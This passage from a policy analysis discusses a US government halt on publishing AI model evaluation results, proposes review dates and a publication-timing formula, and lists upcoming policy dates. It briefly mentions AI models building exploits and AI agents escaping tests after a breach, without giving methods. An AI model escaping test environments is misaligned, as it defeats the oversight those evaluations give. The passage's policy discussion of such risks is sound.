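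According to the Journal's sources, the halt applied while the administration implemented the order. That could have given the halt a useful end date, because Section 3 allowed 60 days and the White House said it had finished on time. Officials could have said in June that the halt covered only cyber results and that they would review it on 1 August, then told the public in August whether they had lifted, narrowed or extended it.

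A review trigger would have prompted another review that same month. Soon after its release in August, the open-weight GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building complete exploits in Anthropic's own tests. If CAISI was withholding a result mainly because only closed models had that ability, that reason had become much weaker.

The earlier formula gives a rough date for publishing a result about a released American model. Suppose there was a 30% chance in early June that adversaries already had the information, and the chance that they still lacked it halved every four months. With the other values unchanged, publication would become the best choice in late September if its other public benefits were worth 10 units, or in late January 2027 if they were worth nothing. Those inputs are guesses, but if officials had written down their own, they would have had a date to work towards, and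 critics could have argued about the numbers. Under quarterly reviews with automatic publication after six months, the same result would have come out at the beginning of December.

A review might also have led to more secrecy. After the July breach at Hugging Face, officials could reasonably have decided to restrict details of how agents escape a test, even though this hadn't worried them in June. A review date also wouldn't have settled who controlled American model testing. It would have required someone to sign a decision, which is difficult when the centre has no permanent director and the order is unclear about who decides on sharing.

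### The next dates

The policy could change several times in the next few months. On 4 October the president announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, which has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists its leaders as the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office, none of whom runs the department that contains the testing centre.

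The administration also has a voluntary accord with six AI companies, and on 3 December it agreed dates with them for some of the work, according to CNA (2026).

| Date | Event | Possible effect on disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | The six companies form internal safety teams and hire external auditors | New evidence about models, which the companies would hold |
| January 2027 | The new Congress meets | Hearings, subpoenas and new bills |
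| 31 January 2027 | Minimum internal standards take effect; board committees aim to have met | A clearer basis for asking companies what they found |
| About 1 February 2027 | The Super Intelligence Force's report is due | Could set rules for publishing evaluations, or leave them as they are |
| No public date | Further records in the Protect Democracy lawsuit | Could reveal the framework or the reasons for redacting it |

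The accord's auditors report to a committee of the company's board, so their work won't replace published government evaluations unless companies choose to release the auditors' work. The White House has also commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's council of science and technology advisers.

Congress could demand the missing documents most directly. Democrats won both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the party's planned oversight includes AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents, and that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to expand incident reporting. A committee could subpoena the framework and the unpublished assessments, but a lasting duty to publish would require a law, which the president could veto.

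The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in June, would write the centre into law and modestly increase its funding. Lawmakers would have to reintroduce it in January if the current Congress doesn't pass it. Transformer's account of the bill mentions no requirement to publish evaluations, so supporters who want one may have to add it.
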